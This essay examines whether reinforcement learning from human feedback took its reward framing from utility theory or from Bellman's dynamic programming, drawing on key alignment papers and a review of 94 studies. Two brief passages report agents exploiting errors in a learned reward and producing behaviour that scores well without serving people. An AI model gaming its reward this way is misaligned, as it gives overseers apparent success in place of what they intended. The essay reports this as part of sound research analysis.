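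*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) continues this line of work. It extends AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learning agent, to a wider class of utility functions that score whole histories. Some hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, which some researchers interpret as a chance that the agent dies. This raises the question of what utility to assign to an unfinished history. The question comes from taking the utility function seriously as a theory, and someone training a chatbot would not need to answer it.

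### What dynamic programming needs from a reward

The reward function of reinforcement learning comes instead from dynamic programming, a method for finding the best plan without comparing every possible plan. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed this method in the 1950s.

Suppose an agent has 20 moves left and can be in any of 10 states, with two possible actions in each. There are more than a million sequences of actions from any starting state. Bellman's method begins with the last move and finds the best action in each state. It then goes back one move and, for each action, adds the immediate reward to the best total available from the state that the action leads to. Repeating this for all 20 moves takes only 10 × 2 × 20 = 400 calculations.

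Dynamic programming saves computation only if the reward has two properties. It has to be Markov, so that the best way to continue from a state is the same however the agent got there. If the reward for the last move could depend on the first, the agent might need a separate plan for every history. The return also has to split into the reward for the current step and a total for the remaining steps, or the method couldn't reuse totals it has already calculated.

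Bellman's method for controlling machines and processes predates reinforcement learning as a field. According to Lambert and colleagues, the word "reward" came from experiments on animal learning, and engineers began to speak of "reinforcement learning" in the 1960s. Later algorithms learned by trial and error but kept Bellman's equation. Their best-known results were in tasks with a clear standard of success, such as winning at backgammon or controlling a fusion reactor. Lambert and colleagues say RLHF borrowed its optimization methods from control theory and applied them to language, where such standards are much harder to find.

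Abel and Ho agree that, historically, the framing had much less to do with what rewards can express than with what they make easy to compute. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, so they fit into many existing algorithms for planning and learning.

The dates support the view that the framing came from the available algorithms. Bowling and colleagues' theorem about which preferences a Markov reward can represent appeared in 2023, 66 years after Bellman published his equation. Silviu Pitis had shown in 2019 how to reconcile the standard model of reinforcement learning with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but Lambert and colleagues say that researchers rarely use his version. If theory had guided the choice of reward, we would expect this work to have come earlier and to have influenced practice more.

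### The reasons researchers gave

The founding papers of reward learning give mixed reasons for the framing. When Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, he observed that people and animals have no visible reward function. He hoped to reverse-engineer one, to teach machines skills by demonstration, and to work out how people weigh factors such as speed and cost. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published two years later, gives two uses, learning a skill from an expert and discovering what reward a natural system is optimizing, and neither is alignment. The method assumed an underlying reward function in order to explain behaviour, not as a theory of what is valuable.

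Alignment is the explicit aim of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. The warning doesn't mention numbers, but on the next page the paper proposes treating value alignment as a "reward maximization process" in which a person and a robot cooperate. Only the person knows the reward function, but both receive the reward it assigns.

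In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, which are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1. If the robot assumed she had simply chosen the items worth most to her, it would learn only that θ is above 0.5. If it considered all values above 0.5 equally likely, it would make 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each to signal that she values them almost equally, and the robot understands, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

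This was an advance on earlier methods, in which the person never tries to teach. But in the model, the person is assumed to have a single fixed θ and to know what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if designers could characterize the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine, so misalignment comes entirely from what the robot doesn't know. They assume that a correct reward function exists, but don't argue for it.

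Some of these assumptions also make the problem easier to solve. Because θ never changes and is the only thing the robot can't observe, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can turn the two-player game into a planning problem for a single agent. For example, with 100 states of the world and 10 possible values of θ, the planning problem has 1,000 hidden states. In a general game of this kind, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had observed. The researchers present this reduction as a benefit of their model, but we can't tell from the paper whether they chose the assumptions for that reason.

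Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give both kinds of reason. They first say that reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where the reward is well specified, and that removing this restriction would greatly widen its use. In the next paragraph they turn to safety. They say that a simple reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg might produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they want, and connect this to concerns about the gap between our values and the objectives of AI systems.

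They cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for those concerns. Armstrong, Soares, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also cite it in their introductions. All four introductions use the book for the idea of a superintelligent system or for a reason to worry about its objectives, but none takes a mathematical model of human values from it.

The abstract of Leike and colleagues' 2018 research agenda closely fits the explanation that the framing came from the available algorithms. It presents the lack of suitable reward functions as an obstacle to applying reinforcement learning, and traces the alignment problem to the difficulty of designing them.

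The body of the agenda is more careful, defining a solution as a policy that behaves as the user intends, without mentioning reward. Supplying a reward function is only one of several ways a user can communicate with an agent, alongside demonstrations and comparisons. Leike and colleagues also credit Dewey with the first formal treatment of the problem, although he had argued against reinforcement learning. They could therefore state the problem without a reward function, and introduced one as part of their solution.

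### Tracing each feature to its source

Researchers' stated reasons don't settle whether the framing came from theory or from the available algorithms, because people can have several motives and mention the one that suits their audience. The models are better evidence. Utility theory and dynamic programming share some requirements, so the most informative features of a model are those that only one of them needs.

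| Feature | Does utility theory need it? | Does dynamic programming need it? | Did Christiano and colleagues use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two outcomes can be ranked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertain outcomes count by their average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choices between gambles set the scale | Yes | No | No |
| The reward depends only on the latest step | No | Yes | Yes, or on the last four observations |
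| The total is a sum of rewards for single steps | No | Yes | Yes |

Both requirements specific to dynamic programming are present. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formulation also meets them, since it scores each step separately and defines value as an expected sum of discounted rewards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a score for a whole history but doesn't say how to divide it among steps. The discounted sum is weaker evidence than the Markov condition that the framing came from the algorithms, because economists also use discounted sums, for example to model saving.

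Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that they had alternatives. Their reward depends on the current observation and action, or in Atari games on the last four observations, but they say it could depend on the whole sequence. They compare clips by adding up rewards without discounting, which they say could be interpreted as assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip, and they say discounting would have been reasonable too. In these footnotes they explain their modelling choices as engineers, without trying to show that human preferences have this form.

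The absence of gambles from Christiano and colleagues' method is just as informative. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers are meaningful because they come from choices between lotteries, like the one that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and asked which was better. They got the scale from the Bradley–Terry model, which they compare to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

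The two scales can differ greatly. Nearly everyone would choose £1 over nothing, and nearly everyone would choose £1 million over nothing, so a model fitted only to those choices would estimate about the same gap in both cases. People's choices between £1 for certain and a 1% chance of £1 million would show that the gaps are different. A reward model can avoid this mistake if it is also trained on closer comparisons and its assumption about noise is correct, but that assumption comes from statistics and the psychology of choice, so the scale itself draws little on utility theory or Bellman's work.

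Christiano and colleagues may have left out gambles for convenience. They found that in some tasks people could compare clips more easily than score them, and comparing gambles between clips would have been harder still. If so, they gave up the part of the theory that justifies the numbers because it was impractical, which is what we would expect if the framing hadn't come from the theory.

The way the researchers handled incomparable clips suggests the same thing. People could say that one clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as an even split but left out any pair that someone couldn't compare. The reward model still gave both clips a score. This is weak evidence, since clips often started from different situations and people may have found some of them unclear. Still, the researchers allowed for gaps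 in people's rankings but had no way to use them in fitting a score.

Researchers sometimes chose the algorithm to suit the way they were learning from people. For example, the learned reward kept changing as new comparisons came in, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which cope with a changing reward. Even so, they describe what remains after learning the reward as a traditional reinforcement learning problem.

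If a feature of the framing came from the algorithm, we would expect researchers to drop it once they no longer needed it. Lambert and colleagues explain that RLHF for language models usually treats a whole answer as one action, gives it a single reward and sets the discount factor to 1. The reward within an answer then no longer has to be Markov or a sum over steps, and this change did not require anyone to revise a theory of value.

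Complete rankings and averages remained after the change, but both explanations predict them, so this test doesn't show where they came from. The historical record is better evidence, since Dewey and others used utility functions while rejecting reinforcement learning, and Armstrong treated values as preferences although no algorithm required it. Most plausibly, the move from values to preferences and utilities came largely from theory, while the move from a utility for whole histories to a Markov reward came from the algorithms.

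### A review of 94 papers

Smart and colleagues provide broader evidence of what researchers assume. In their review, they found that most alignment papers let preferences stand in for values. They chose four highly cited papers and collected 576 others, published from 2016 to 2024, that cited them. They ranked these by citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two people read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

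In the table below, kappa (agreement beyond chance) can be low even when readers usually agree, if nearly every paper gets the same answer.

| Finding | Share of papers | Readers' agreement on the question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Use utility maximization | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
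| Describe values only in thin terms | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

The findings about measurement and preferences are the most reliable. The figure for missing definitions is less reliable, since two readers disagreed about a quarter of the time. They agreed barely half the time on whether a paper treats values as unchanging, so the 53% figure is very weak evidence. Smart and colleagues put the average agreement at about 85%, but the average of the 15 figures they list is 70%.

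The selection of papers is a greater problem. All four starting papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, concern training on people's preferences, and researchers who cite such work usually use preferences themselves. Smart and colleagues concede that the high share of utility maximization isn't surprising, since RLHF has it built in. A sample that started from Dewey, or from work on machine ethics, might look quite different. The sample also ends in 2024, so it misses most of the recent growth in training on written principles.

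The review therefore describes research on learning from preferences better than it describes alignment research in general. As the algorithms explanation predicts, a typical paper in that area assumes that values can be measured and doesn't specify what they are.

Smart and colleagues interpret the same silence as evidence of a hidden theory. They argue that anyone who adopts preference optimization is committed, whether or not they say so, to believing that values are individual, rational, unchanging and reducible to a single quantity. Smart and colleagues trace these beliefs to economics. The silence fits this interpretation too, because people seldom state a theory that everyone around them accepts.

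Using a method doesn't commit anyone to believing its assumptions. An economist can model shoppers as perfectly rational to predict the price of bread without thinking that real shoppers are. Likewise, a researcher can fit one score to many people's choices because it improves a chatbot, without holding any view about the nature of value. The review shows what the methods assume, but finding out what the researchers believed would require asking them or reading what they wrote about the limits of their work.

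### Whether researchers knew they were substituting

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues observe that the literature often speaks of "human preferences" or "human values", and then say whose preferences they used. Paid labelers compared the answers, following instructions written by the researchers, who also answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers wrote the prompts, so their idea of what the system was useful for also affected the result. Ouyang and colleagues say that they don't claim any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and that their procedure doesn't align the model with any broader notion of human values.

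This modesty seems to be common among developers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of documents published by language model developers, found that most developers don't claim their objectives represent human values. It gives two exceptions. Anthropic based such a claim partly on including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Claude's constitution, and called the declaration one of the most representative sources of human values it could find. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that its training ensures "harmony with human values".

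In their disclaimer, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have used the wrong people's preferences, but they leave open whether preferences of any kind can represent values. Leike and colleagues similarly set aside only the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. Christiano and colleagues' footnotes are about the form of the reward. These researchers therefore knew that they had chosen particular raters and a convenient kind of reward. They said less about the step from values to preferences, which earlier writers had also taken without argument.

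Many practitioners may never have considered the question. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert says that people who work on RLHF mostly try to improve a model's performance on specific skills and don't measure how well it matches specific values. A team like that doesn't need a theory of value, and "human values" in its paper's introduction may be little more than the customary name for the field.

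### The case for starting with a tractable version

Even if the available algorithms determined much of the framing, it may still have been a sensible place to start. Leike and colleagues defend this approach, saying they aim for a "minimal viable product", the simplest version that would work in practice. They point out that physicists haven't unified gravity with the other forces but understand physics well enough to fly to the moon.

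They also answer the complaint about missing definitions. Most people can learn what others want without being able to define it, and machine learning has been good at learning vague concepts from examples. Nobody had to define a cat before training a network to distinguish cats from dogs. Some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case learning from examples would be the only option.

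The early results supported working on reward learning without waiting for philosophers to agree about value. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, although it was unclear how to write a reward for one by hand. Across their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The experiments also showed that agents could exploit errors in the learned reward unless people kept supplying new comparisons.

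Critics worry mainly that the field will not move beyond its initial framing. Lambert and colleagues warn that assumptions inherited from earlier technologies can become blind spots. Smart and colleagues fear that current practices will become norms before anyone has worked out what values are. So far, developers have dropped discounting when they no longer needed it and started to write down their principles, but they still commonly reduce a rater's judgment to "chosen" and "rejected".

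Whether a simplification is safe to build on depends largely on whether people can see its errors. They can easily check whether a spacecraft reached the moon, a robot did a backflip, or a picture shows a cat. There is no comparable check on whether a reward model has captured honesty or kindness. According to Lambert and colleagues, the most common test measures how often the reward model agrees with comparisons held back from its training, and published figures range from about 60% to 75%. But those comparisons come from the same process as the training data, so the test can't detect anything that comparisons leave out, such as Ada's and Ben's different reasons for choosing the same answer.
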